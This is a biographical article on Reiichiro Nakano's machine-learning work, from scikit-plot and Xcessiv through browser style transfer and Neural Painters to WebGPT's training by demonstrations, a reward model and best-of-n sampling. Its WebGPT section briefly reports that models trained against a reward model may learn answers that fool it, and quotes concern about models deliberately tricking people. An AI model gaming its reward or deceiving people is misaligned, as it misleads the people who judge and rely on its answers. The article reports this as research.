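# Reiichiro Nakano: from open-source machine learning tools to WebGPT and Operator

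## Open-source tools for machine learning, 2017–2018

Reiichiro Nakano is a machine learning researcher at OpenAI. He is the first-named author of the paper on WebGPT (December 2021), a language model that searched the web and cited its sources, and he later worked on Operator (January 2025), an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. His 2025 speaker biography from MIT Technology Review gives his main research interest as "interfacing AI systems with the real world". In February and March 2017, he started two free software projects for people who build predictive models, scikit-plot, which draws charts, and Xcessiv, which combines models. He then experimented with images, and some of these experiments ran in a web browser. His first two papers date from 2019, according to his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

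In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, into an output, such as a label or a price. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. Training uses examples to adjust a model's numbers and gradually reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, often by giving each category a probability. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can then generate text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower task. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, so nobody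 has to supply the right action for every situation.

### Scikit-plot

Scikit-learn is a free library for the programming language Python that provides the standard methods of machine learning through one set of commands. A user calls `fit` to train any model and `predict` to get its answers on new data. The results are mostly numbers, and the user has to write more code to chart them with Matplotlib, Python's usual drawing library. Scikit-plot supplies that code, with one function for each common chart.

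Nakano explained why he wrote Scikit-plot in its README, the introduction that accompanies the code. The same text appears as *Welcome to Scikit-plot* on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python libraries. He wrote that the project came from "an unartistic data scientist's dreadful realization" that visualization is central to the work rather than an afterthought. He argued that people understand a colored grid with labels faster than a line of bracketed numbers, and that anyone who pays for data science will want to see pictures of the results.

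The documentation of Scikit-plot (2017) groups its functions into four modules. The metrics module contains most of the charts for judging a classifier, including the calibration curve, which shows whether, for example, events that the model rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Gain and lift charts, in the same module, show how much better the model is than chance at putting the likeliest cases at the top of a list. The estimators module plots learning curves (performance against the amount of training data) and ranks the input variables by importance. The clusterer module is for models that group unlabeled examples. Its elbow plot shows how the fit improves as the number of groups rises, so that the user can choose the number where the gains level off. The decomposition module covers principal component analysis, a method for reducing many columns of data to a few. One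 of its charts shows how much of the variation remains after the reduction, and another plots the data on the two components that capture the most variation.

The confusion matrix best shows what such a chart is for. Suppose a user tests a classifier of handwritten digits on 300 images, 100 each of the digits 1, 4 and 9. The counts below are invented.

| True digit | Read as 1 | Read as 4 | Read as 9 |
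|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 78 | 19 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 91 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 266 out of 300, for an accuracy of 88.7 percent. That one figure hides where the trouble lies. Of the 34 errors, 27 are mix-ups between fours and nines, and they run mainly in one direction: the classifier takes 19 fours for nines and only 8 nines for fours. Reading along a row gives the recall for a digit, the share of its true examples that the classifier finds, which is 91 percent for nines. Reading down a column gives the precision. The classifier answered "nine" 111 times and was right 91 times, or 82 percent. Someone with this table in front of them would leave the ones alone and go looking for more training images of fours, especially fours with a closed top. In scikit-plot, once the user has imported the library under its customary short name, a single call draws the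 matrix as a colored grid:

`skplt.metrics.plot_confusion_matrix(y_true, y_pred)`

Here `y_true` is the list of correct labels and `y_pred` the list of the model's answers.

Nakano's own example in the README is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A classifier that outputs probabilities needs a cut-off above which the answer counts as yes. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the rate of true cases caught against the rate of false alarms for every possible cut-off. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. Because the curve applies only to yes-or-no questions, a model that reads ten digits needs ten curves, each treating one digit as "yes" and the rest as "no". Scikit-plot draws all ten and adds two averages. The micro-average pools all the yes-or-no decisions before computing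 a curve. The macro-average is the mean of the ten curves, so it weights rare and common digits equally.

As with the confusion matrix, the function needs only the true labels and the model's output, regardless of which software produced them. In a second example by Nakano on PyPI, the classifier is a neural network built in Keras, a separate library, and the plotting call has the same form. Nakano introduced this design when he added the plain functions in version 0.2.0, one day after the first numbered release. In September 2017 he marked the older interface for removal.

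According to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages, scikit-plot's code repository was created on the morning of 4 February 2017 and the package was first uploaded that afternoon. The first numbered version followed on 17 February, and piwheels' release list for *scikit-plot* shows three more before the end of the month. Later versions added charts for principal components, then calibration curves, then gain and lift charts. The last release, 0.3.7, came out on 19 August 2018 and added an option to hide the counts in the confusion matrix. Users contributed that option and several of the smaller features, but Nakano made 114 of the 128 code changes recorded by Ecosyste.ms, and twelve other people made the remaining 14.

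By August 2025, about 2,400 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly how people bookmark software on the code-hosting site. Nobody changed the code in the year to May 2025. Ecosyste.ms still counted 362,099 downloads in a single month in early 2026, more than seven years after the last release. Such counts include automatic installations by servers that rebuild other software, so they are a poor measure of how many people still choose the library, but they do show that a lot of existing code still depends on it.

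Scikit-plot may not work fully with newer versions of the libraries it depends on. It requires scikit-learn 0.18 or later, Matplotlib 1.4 or later and SciPy 0.9 or later, with no upper limits. An installer will therefore pair code from 2018 with the newest versions of those libraries, and a scikit-plot function will fail if it relies on something they have since dropped. A small problem of this kind arose while the project was still active. According to the October 2017 release notes on Ecosyste.ms, a contributor replaced a color scheme that had become obsolete. A user today can install older versions of the supporting libraries or use a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the code.

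The fork has nearly the same name, scikit-plots. Its earliest archived versions date from August 2024, and its introduction, PyPI's *Welcome to 101 Scikit-plots*, repeats Nakano's text almost word for word, including the reference to an unartistic data scientist. An early version kept the import name `scikitplot` so that old programs could call it without changes. The installation notes in Anaconda's *scikit-plots* list a maintenance branch for 0.3.7, the version number of Nakano's final release, as well as later lines of development.

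### Xcessiv

Nakano began Xcessiv in March 2017 for people still trying out dozens of candidate models. He described it on GitHub as a tool for "the biggest, craziest, and most excessive stacked ensembles you can think of".

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, in the simplest case by a vote. Stacking, which David Wolpert described in 1992, replaces the vote with another model that learns from data how much weight to give each member. The walkthrough in Xcessiv's documentation uses a standard dataset of 569 breast tumors, each with 30 measurements and a label of malignant or benign.

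1. Divide the 569 rows into five parts, or folds, of about 114 rows, with the same mix of malignant and benign in each.
2. Take one base model, for instance a random forest (a large number of decision trees that vote). Train it on four folds and use it to predict the fifth. Do this five times, leaving out a different fold each time. Every row now has an out-of-fold prediction, one from a model that did not have that row in its training data.
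3. Repeat with the other base models. Their predictions make up a new table, with one row per tumor and one or more columns per model. The documentation calls these columns meta-features.
4. Train a second-level model on the new table, with the true diagnoses as the answers to learn.

Let *x* be the measurements for a tumor in fold *k*, *y* its diagnosis, and *f*₋ₖ a base model trained on every fold except *k*. The meta-feature is *z* = *f*₋ₖ(*x*), and the second-level model is trained to predict *y* from the *z* values of all the base models.

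Using out-of-fold predictions prevents leakage, in which information about the right answers gets into the inputs. If each base model predicted the rows it had trained on, a random forest's predictions would match the true diagnoses almost everywhere, because a forest comes close to memorizing its training data. The second-level model would then learn to follow the forest and disregard the other models, and its weights would be wrong for new patients, whose data the forest has not memorized. Out-of-fold predictions contain about as many errors as the base models make on unfamiliar data, so the second-level model learns weights that still suit new cases.

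Training each model five times is slow on large datasets. Xcessiv also allowed blending, a faster method in which each base model trains once on one part of the data and predicts the rest, and the second-level model learns only from that remainder. The documentation recommends folds for small datasets and a single split for large ones. With either method, the split had to be the same every time, because Xcessiv saved each model's predictions and combined them later, and predictions from different splits could not be combined properly.

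In the walkthrough, the user has ten base models: one random forest, five logistic regressions with different settings, and four models of a type called extra trees. The user picks the best of each type, combines them with another logistic regression, and gets an accuracy of 0.968, higher than any of the base models. This is weak evidence for stacking. The accuracy amounts to about 551 correct diagnoses out of 569, so a handful of cases would change the ranking, and the user chose the three base models by their scores on the same data. In the README, Nakano made the much broader claim that stacking is "an almost surefire method" of beating any single model, but gave no measurements to support it. He also said, more plausibly, that stacking is so fiddly to program correctly that few people bothered with it outside Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests.

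Xcessiv automated the work of training models and recording their results, which users managed through a web interface. The user still wrote short pieces of Python to load the data, define the folds, name the models and specify how to score them, or picked from presets. Xcessiv could first test a new model on a small sample dataset, and it then locked the model's definition so that later results stayed comparable. Each training run went into a queue for separate worker processes, which could run several at once if the computer had the capacity. A worker trained the model, saved its out-of-fold predictions to the project folder and wrote the scores to a database. The user could close the browser while this happened.

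Xcessiv also helped users choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees in a forest. It could try every combination on a grid, draw combinations at random, or run a Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to pick the next settings. It skipped any combination it had already run. Users could build an ensemble by ticking boxes next to the models they wanted, or let the program add models one at a time, keeping whichever helped most. They could then export the ensemble as an ordinary Python file or use it as a base model for another layer of stacking. Xcessiv created the file by pasting pieces of source code together, and according to the documentation, the result sometimes needs fixing by hand. Nakano also recommended the application to people with no interest in ensembles, as a way to keep track of hundreds of trial models.

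Xcessiv never left alpha, an early and unstable stage of software development, and Nakano warned that future versions might not open existing project files. The repository was last changed on 6 June 2018, fifteen months after the project started, according to Ecosyste.ms. In April 2025 the project had 1,268 stars and 22 open issues.

### Employment in Tokyo

In a December 2018 guest post for Magenta, a Google project on machine learning in art and music, Nakano (2018) described himself as a software engineer at a Tokyo startup. His day job did not involve machine learning, which he studied in his "limited free time". He did not name the startup, mention a degree or say when he took the job, so it is unclear whether he held it when he began scikit-plot almost two years earlier. The README's "data scientist" is a self-deprecating joke and poor evidence of a job title. Four months later, in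 *Neural Painters*, Nakano (2019) gave his affiliation as "Independent Researcher", again in Tokyo.

He also mentioned in the Magenta post that he owned no GPU, the type of processor people usually use to train neural networks. He relied on the free GPUs in Colaboratory, Google's online programming service, and had to be selective about which ideas he tried. Not having a GPU had hardly mattered for his earlier tools. The random forest in the Xcessiv walkthrough, for example, takes about five seconds to process, but the neural networks he was by then adapting for the browser needed far more computation.

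## Neural style transfer and other image experiments, 2017–2019

Nakano's first browser project redrew photographs in the style of paintings using neural style transfer, a technique in which a neural network combines the content of one image with the visual style of another. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced the technique in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), where they redrew a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and several other paintings.

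### Content loss and style loss

Gatys and his co-authors started from VGG, a network that other researchers had trained to recognize objects in photographs. VGG is a convolutional network, so each layer slides a set of small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Early layers keep nearly all the pixel detail, while late layers keep mainly the objects and their arrangement. Style transfer uses these responses to compare images, without changing VGG.

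The content loss compares the new image with the photograph in a late layer. Let *F*ᵢⱼ be the response of filter *i* at position *j* to the new image, and *P*ᵢⱼ the response to the photograph. Then

content loss = ½ Σ (*F*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢⱼ)²

A low value means that the two images show much the same things in the same places, even if their pixels differ.

The style loss compares the new image with the painting using a table called the Gram matrix, computed for each layer. The entry for filters *i* and *j* is *G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ, the product of their responses summed over every position *k*. Suppose one filter responds to yellow and another to curved strokes. Their entry is large for a painting full of curved yellow strokes, wherever on the canvas the strokes are. Summing over positions therefore keeps the painting's texture but discards its layout. The style loss is the squared difference between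 the painting's Gram matrices and the new image's, combined over five layers from early to late.

The total to minimize is α × content loss + β × style loss. The computer starts with random noise and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the total, and by how much. It adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the total, then repeats. Raising β relative to α brings out more of the painting's texture and preserves less of the photograph. Gatys and colleagues set β at 1,000 or 10,000 times α.

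### Style transfer in the browser

Repeating this process for every picture is slow. In 2016, Justin Johnson and colleagues used the same kinds of loss to train a separate network that did the whole conversion in one pass, but each network could imitate only one painting. Nakano's 2017 demo ran networks of this type in the browser with deeplearn.js, a new JavaScript library from Google. Visitors downloaded about 6.6 MB for each style they tried. On the demo's page, Nakano pointed out that visitors' pictures never left their computers, because the site sent them the model instead of sending their pictures to a server. According to the *StyleTransfer* page in the documentation for ml5, another JavaScript library, ml5's version is "heavily based" on Nakano's code.

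Users told Nakano that they wanted to supply their own style images. With the 2017 design, each new style required a powerful GPU, several hours of training and a fair amount of technical knowledge. Nakano searched the literature for a model that accepted any style and chose the one in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues, 2017), partly because Magenta had already published the code and the trained networks.

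The model builds on an earlier finding that one network can paint in 32 styles if it has a different set of normalization constants for each. For every filter, the network takes a response *z*, subtracts the filter's mean μ over the image, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then applies two constants that depend on the style:

*z*′ = γ(*z* − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β set the scale and the average level of each filter's responses (this β is unrelated to the weight on the style loss). Ghiasi and her co-authors added a style prediction network, which computes these constants from any painting. It reduces the painting to 100 numbers, then expands those into 2,758 constants. A style transfer network uses the constants to redraw the photograph. They trained the two networks together on 79,433 paintings, and found that results on unfamiliar paintings kept improving until the training set reached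 about 16,000. The method is faster than adjusting pixels directly, but its average style loss on unfamiliar paintings was 19,500, against 11,200 for the slower method. Ghiasi and her colleagues call the two comparable, though the first figure is 74 percent higher. The content losses were about equal.

In November 2018, Nakano moved the model to TensorFlow.js, the successor to deeplearn.js. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2019), in *TensorFlow.js*, describe it as a JavaScript library compatible enough with Python's TensorFlow that models can pass between the two. Nakano kept the style prediction and style transfer networks separate so that the browser could access the 100 numbers passed from one to the other. In the project's README, *Arbitrary style transfer in TensorFlow.js* (2018), he explained that a weighted average of the numbers for two paintings blends their styles. Users can also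 control the strength of the effect by averaging the painting's numbers with those of the photograph itself, and giving the photograph more weight makes the style fainter.

### Making the model small enough to download

The two networks together totaled 44.2 MB, which Nakano thought was too much for visitors to a web page to download. He replaced both with smaller ones. The times below come from his own benchmark.

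| Network | Version | Size (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style prediction | Original, Inception-v3 | 36.3 | 0.439 |
| Style prediction | Replacement, MobileNetV2 | 9.6 | 0.047 |
| Style transfer | Original, ordinary convolutions | 7.9 | 2.51 |
| Style transfer | Replacement, mostly depthwise separable convolutions | 2.4 | 0.90 |

He trained the replacements by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. For style prediction, the large network was Inception-v3, an image classifier that Ghiasi and colleagues had adapted, and the small one was MobileNetV2, which Google had designed for phones. Nakano gave both networks the same batches of paintings and textures, and adjusted only MobileNetV2 to reduce the mean squared difference between their style numbers. He trained it for about 73,000 steps, compared with 4 million for the original model.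 Distillation can need so few steps because the large network has already learned the task and supplies an exact target for any image.

The style transfer network was already small, but it took up most of the computing time. Nakano replaced 13 of its 16 convolutional layers with depthwise separable convolutions. In an ordinary convolution, each filter covers all the channels (the separate maps of responses from the previous layer) at once. A layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. A depthwise separable convolution first applies a separate 3 × 3 filter to each channel, which takes 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, and then mixes the channels at each position, which takes 128 × 128 = 16,384. The total is 17,536, less than an eighth as many. Nakano trained the new layers to match the old network's output pixel by pixel and stopped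 after about 110,000 training steps.

The download fell to 12.0 MB, and the combined time for one picture fell from about 2.9 seconds to 0.9. Most of the reduction in size came from MobileNetV2, and most of the reduction in time came from the separable convolutions. Nakano did not measure the loss in picture quality, though he wrote in the README that MobileNetV2 came "at the expense of some quality". He stopped training each network when he was satisfied with how the results looked. He also had not tuned any settings, and he published the code partly so that people with more computing power than he had on Colaboratory's free GPUs could improve on it.

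Magenta's staff noticed the demo online and contacted Nakano, who contributed the code and trained model that became the starting point of Magenta's new JavaScript image library. While preparing the release, they found that some phones produced blank pictures. Their graphics chips stored numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, so very small values turned into zero. Scaling up certain weights fixed the problem. Nakano wrote that nothing he had done was "particularly technically difficult" and that few people were using distillation to bring models to the browser. He hoped that others would look for similar easy gains.

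### Neural Painters

In *Neural Painters* (April 2019), Nakano built pictures out of brushstrokes rather than setting the color of each pixel, as style transfer does. In 2018, Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues had trained SPIRAL, a neural network that chooses a series of actions, to operate a free painting program called MyPaint. MyPaint turns a stroke's settings into an image, but it doesn't provide a gradient, which would show how a slightly longer or darker stroke would have changed the result. SPIRAL therefore learned by reinforcement learning. It received a reward only when a painting was complete, so it needed many attempts to learn which strokes had helped.

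Nakano's solution was to train a neural network, the neural painter, to imitate MyPaint one stroke at a time. It takes twelve numbers: the pressure at the start and end of the stroke, the brush size, three values for color, and the coordinates of three points that define a curve. It outputs an image of the stroke. Unlike MyPaint, the neural painter is differentiable, so the computer can trace an error in the finished picture back through it to the settings of each stroke and correct each stroke separately.

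He built the painter in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, but it smoothed away the dotted texture of the larger brushes. The second used a generative adversarial network, which produced rougher strokes that were closer to MyPaint's. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator draws a stroke from the twelve numbers, and the discriminator receives the numbers together with a stroke and learns to tell MyPaint's strokes from the generator's. Accuracy matters because the agent trains only on the imitation, and its strokes then have to work in MyPaint itself.

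The agent takes a target image and produces a list of strokes, and another discriminator compares the painted copy with the target. Nakano tested it on handwritten digits, old Japanese characters and photographs of celebrities, and replayed the strokes in MyPaint. SPIRAL had needed several computers with multiple processors for a few days, while his experiments ran on a single Colaboratory GPU. He attributed the difference partly to the gradients. He also observed that when SPIRAL painted faces, later strokes completely covered the first few, while his agent's early strokes stayed visible. The paper does not compare the two agents' errors or their training times on the same machine, so the evidence for faster training is the large gap in hardware.

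The method has trouble with settings that can only take certain values. MyPaint's switch for lifting the brush is either 0 or 1, but a neural network also accepts values in between, and for those Nakano's painter produced strokes that flickered and faded. When he let the agent use the switch, it soon produced only invisible strokes. No small change would then make any stroke visible, so the gradient was zero and training stopped. Nakano removed the switch and left the general problem unsolved.

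He also tried to make the agent draw digits as people do. With the original training alone, it used nearly the same sequence of strokes for every digit and drew an 8 as a 3 with closed loops. Nakano drew one example of each digit by hand, trained the agent to copy those strokes, and then resumed the original training. The agent then drew all its zeros counter-clockwise and its ones from top to bottom. This method works only if someone labels each digit, and one example cannot cover a digit that people write in two ways, such as a 7 with or without a bar.

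The remaining experiments needed no agent. Nakano adjusted the strokes directly until an image classifier responded as strongly as possible to a category such as "panda" or "violin". Using several classifiers at once gave better pictures because the quirks of each one had less influence. In what he called intrinsic style transfer, he minimized the content loss and dropped the style loss, so the strokes had to reproduce what was in a photograph while the brush determined how the result looked. Restricting the brush to shades of gray changed the style considerably.

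Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. Nakano cites StrokeNet but says he did not know of it when he developed his approach. *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which appeared the month before his paper, also trains an agent through a differentiable network that draws strokes. Later work uses more realistic paint. *Birth of a Painting* (2025) lists Nakano's painter among methods that use only one or two colors per stroke and cannot blend or smudge paint as a human painter would.

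### Why VGG suits style transfer

Nakano returned to style transfer in August 2019 with a comment in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. The editors had invited researchers to respond to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) lists an affiliation, such as MIT, Google Brain or OpenAI, for every participant except Nakano.

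An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and his co-authors argued that such changes exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. With a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

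It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum taken over δ

Floppy ears on a dog are a robust feature. Non-robust features also predict the label, but people cannot see them, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. To show that non-robust features exist, the researchers altered images imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier mistook each category for another, then relabeled the images to match the mistake. Every label in the new set was wrong to a person, but a classifier trained on it still got 43.7 percent of unaltered test images right, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten categories.

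Nakano noticed a graph of how well five types of network learned from a dataset of this kind, made with a network called ResNet-50. VGG was far behind the others, and it was also known as the one network that worked well for style transfer without special tricks. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) proposed that these two facts were connected. Both losses in style transfer compare a classifier's responses. If those responses depend on patterns that people cannot see, the computer can lower the loss by adjusting those patterns, and the picture will look wrong. VGG might give better pictures because it picks up fewer of them.

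Nakano tested this with two copies of ResNet-50, one with ordinary weights and one with weights from robust training, which uses images altered to be as misleading as possible and so discourages reliance on non-robust features. The robust copy produced far better pictures. At first glance they looked as good as VGG's, though they were noisier and had more visible artifacts. The style transfer code was identical for both copies and only the weights differed, so this was a direct test for ResNet-50. It was also informal, because Nakano tried several settings for each network and image, chose the best outputs by hand, and judged them by eye.

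Under the heading "VGG remains a mystery", Nakano acknowledged that the result did not explain VGG's success at style transfer. If natural robustness were the reason, VGG should be more robust than other networks. In published tests, VGG was slightly more robust than ResNet, but AlexNet, an older network with a poor reputation for style transfer, was more robust than both. He concluded that robustness might be sufficient but not necessary for good style transfer, and that robust training might be hiding the real fault in other networks.

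Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied with experiments of their own. AlexNet did work, they found, as long as the style loss used its early layers. They also found that the choice of network hardly mattered for the content loss and mattered a great deal for the style loss. They therefore stopped asking how robust a network's final answers were and measured the layers that style transfer uses:

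*R*(*f*) = E[max ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*₁)‖] / E[‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖]

Here *f* is the output of a layer, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are random images, and *x*′ is any image very close to *x*₁. The numerator is the furthest a tiny change to an image can move the layer's output, and the denominator is the usual distance between the outputs for two unrelated images. A value of 0.1 means that the worst tiny change moves the output a tenth as far as switching to a different picture, so lower values mean a more robust layer. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. When the researchers based the style loss on a single layer, VGG and AlexNet worked with early layers and failed with late ones, while the robust ResNet worked even with its last. This removes Nakano's objection about AlexNet and strengthens his hypothesis. *A Self-supervised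 Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) takes up the idea and reports a pattern that fits it: adversarial examples made from VGG's features fool other networks more often than those made from an ordinary ResNet's, and robust training narrows the gap by improving the ResNet's.

In 2021, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos gave a different explanation in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*. They pointed out that VGG transfers style about as well with random weights as with trained ones. A network with random weights has learned no features, robust or otherwise, so VGG's advantage must come from its architecture. They traced ResNet's problem to its residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. These additions build up from layer to layer, so a few responses in the late layers become very large while the rest stay small. Those few peaks dominate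 the Gram matrix, and the computer copies the corresponding patterns of the painting and neglects the others. Removing the shortcuts from ResNet greatly improved its pictures, and adding shortcuts to a network resembling VGG made its pictures much worse.

Their remedy is to smooth the network's responses before calculating the losses, without changing the network itself. They asked paid online raters which of two pictures looked more like the style image. The raters preferred the smoothed ResNet to the ordinary one 83 percent of the time, and to ordinary VGG 67 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence than hand-picked examples, and *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) adopts the same explanation. The explanation also accounts for AlexNet, which has no residual connections. Yet Nakano's robust ResNet kept all its shortcuts and still transferred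 style well, so the shortcuts alone do not determine how well a network transfers style. Robust training may also smooth the responses, which would agree with his suspicion that it hides the real fault.

Nakano also worked on language that year. In *Designing dialogue systems*, Ilić, Nakano and Hajnal (2019) trained a sarcastic chatbot on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs and ran it in the browser. Eight raters judged that about half of its 105 replies fit the conversation.

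## WebGPT: teaching a language model to browse and cite, 2021

By October 2021 Nakano had joined OpenAI and co-written *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) with eleven others. In the paper, a language model wrote 100 solutions to each school-level problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered only once.

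WebGPT followed in December. It was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 wrote fluently, but OpenAI acknowledged when it announced WebGPT that such models tend to make up information when a task requires obscure facts. A model that searches the web can work from current pages, and if it quotes them, readers can check what it wrote.

*WebGPT* states that Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman "jointly led the project", developed the code, ran all the data collection and experiments, and wrote the paper. A note on the first page marks Nakano, Hilton and Balaji as equal contributors in random order, so Nakano is listed first of the eighteen names by chance. The paper also credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual errors in language models. Hilton later gave his motive in an interview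 for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, saying he wanted to be sure that future models were "not saying false things or worse, deliberately trying to trick us". The paper presents its arguments jointly, and nobody outside the team can tell which of them began with Nakano.

### One question, step by step

WebGPT's browser had no pictures. A program fetched each page, reduced it to text and put it into a written summary of the situation, and the model replied with a single command. (Operator would later work from screenshots.) The paper prints one of these summaries, for the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" It lists four actions so far:

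1. *Search* for "how to train crows to bring you gifts". The browser sends this to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and returns a page of results with numbered links.
2. *Click* on "Gifts From Crows", a page on the site Outside My Window.
3. *Quote* a sentence from the page, according to which crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. The browser saves the sentence with the page's title and domain name.
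4. Go *back* to the search results.

The list is followed by the results now on the screen, a count of the actions left (96) and a prompt for the next action. The model could open another link, search again, scroll, look for a phrase on the page, or stop. It could not fill in forms, which limited the harm it could do through live web access. The researchers expected this risk to grow with more capable models. The summary was also the model's only memory. Each command started afresh from the latest summary, so the model lost anything it had read but not quoted.

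Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop or ran out of actions or space for quotes. It then received only the question and the numbered quotes, and wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited them by number. The browser accepted a quote only if the same words appeared on the page, so WebGPT could not invent a reference, although it could still misreport a real one in its answer. The researchers removed all links to Reddit and Quora, where the model might have found answers to copy.

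### Training on demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could already summarize a passage, but it had not learned the browser's commands, so Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, most with a university degree, to answer questions using the same browser through a more convenient interface. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like why some words count as rude.

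The contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, each a complete search with a written answer, and 21,548 comparisons between two answers that models had written to the same question. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10. In total, the contractors spent about 5,100 hours, with about 1,550 on demonstrations and 3,590 on comparisons. Five people supplied about half of the data.

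Behavior cloning trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations to predict, at each step, the contractor's next command from a summary of what was on the screen. After enough examples, the model could run a search and write an answer with references. Cloning only teaches imitation, though, and gives the model no measure of whether one answer is better than another.

The comparisons supplied that measure. In the full version of the task, a contractor read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, then decided which answer was better overall. Contractors were supposed to give the most weight to unsupported information, followed by failure to answer the main question. Only the overall verdict was used in training. Two contractors judging the same pair agreed about 73 percent of the time, which limits how well any model could predict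 their choices.

From these verdicts, the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a question and an answer with its references and gives the answer a score. The difference between two scores, *d*, stands for the probability that a contractor would prefer the first answer to the second:

*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives it 88 percent. Training adjusted the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer. Conversely, a preference rate *p* corresponds to a gap of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points.

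Nakano and colleagues then tried two ways of using the scores. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the cloned model researched and answered questions by itself and received the reward model's score as its reward. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, so a model trained hard against it may learn to write answers that score well but that people dislike. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's choices differed more from the cloned model's. After each full search, they also had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes, which made training about twice as efficient.

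The other method, rejection sampling or best-of-*n*, leaves the cloned model unchanged. The model produces *n* answers, and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. The verifier for math problems works the same way, but it was trained on whether solutions reached the correct final answer, while WebGPT's reward model was trained on people's preferences.

Contractors preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the plain cloned model 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for answers from reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought hardly any further gain. The researchers suggest that best-of-64 did better because the web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many more sites and choose with hindsight. They also suspect that answers from reinforcement learning fooled the reward model more easily, because it had learned mainly from answers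 produced by the other methods, but they tested neither explanation.

Best-of-64 requires enough computing to write 64 answers and throw away 63, but this may still be an efficient use of computing. In the team's experiments, doubling the number of parameters raised an answer's score by roughly 0.09 points. Going from the smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, to the largest, with 175 billion, takes almost eight doublings, which would add about 0.7 points. By this rough estimate, choosing among 64 answers helped about as much as making the model 230 times larger. However, adding more samples does not always help. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter verifier did worse when it had more than 400 solutions to choose from, probably because some of the extra ones were wrong in ways it could not detect.

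### How good the answers were

The main results are for the largest model with best-of-64. In one test, contractors preferred its answers to those that people had written using the same browser 56 percent of the time. The two were about equal in factual accuracy. Nakano and colleagues took the preference result as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people should not be expected to beat them, though they allowed that it might do so by being less erratic than the people it copies.

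The 56 percent figure compares the best of 64 attempts by the model with a single attempt by a person. The contractors also followed the same procedure as in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so the test measured WebGPT by the standard it was built to meet.

A second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so the researchers removed them from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new raters, who had not seen the detailed instructions, and told them to check doubtful facts with a search engine. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69 percent of the time. An earlier system that used much less computing power had won 23 percent of comparisons with the same kind of Reddit answer. The researchers put less weight on this test than on the first because WebGPT's style differed from Reddit's even without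 the citations, and many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies. People also go to Reddit for original, simplified explanations, which the raters were not told to reward.

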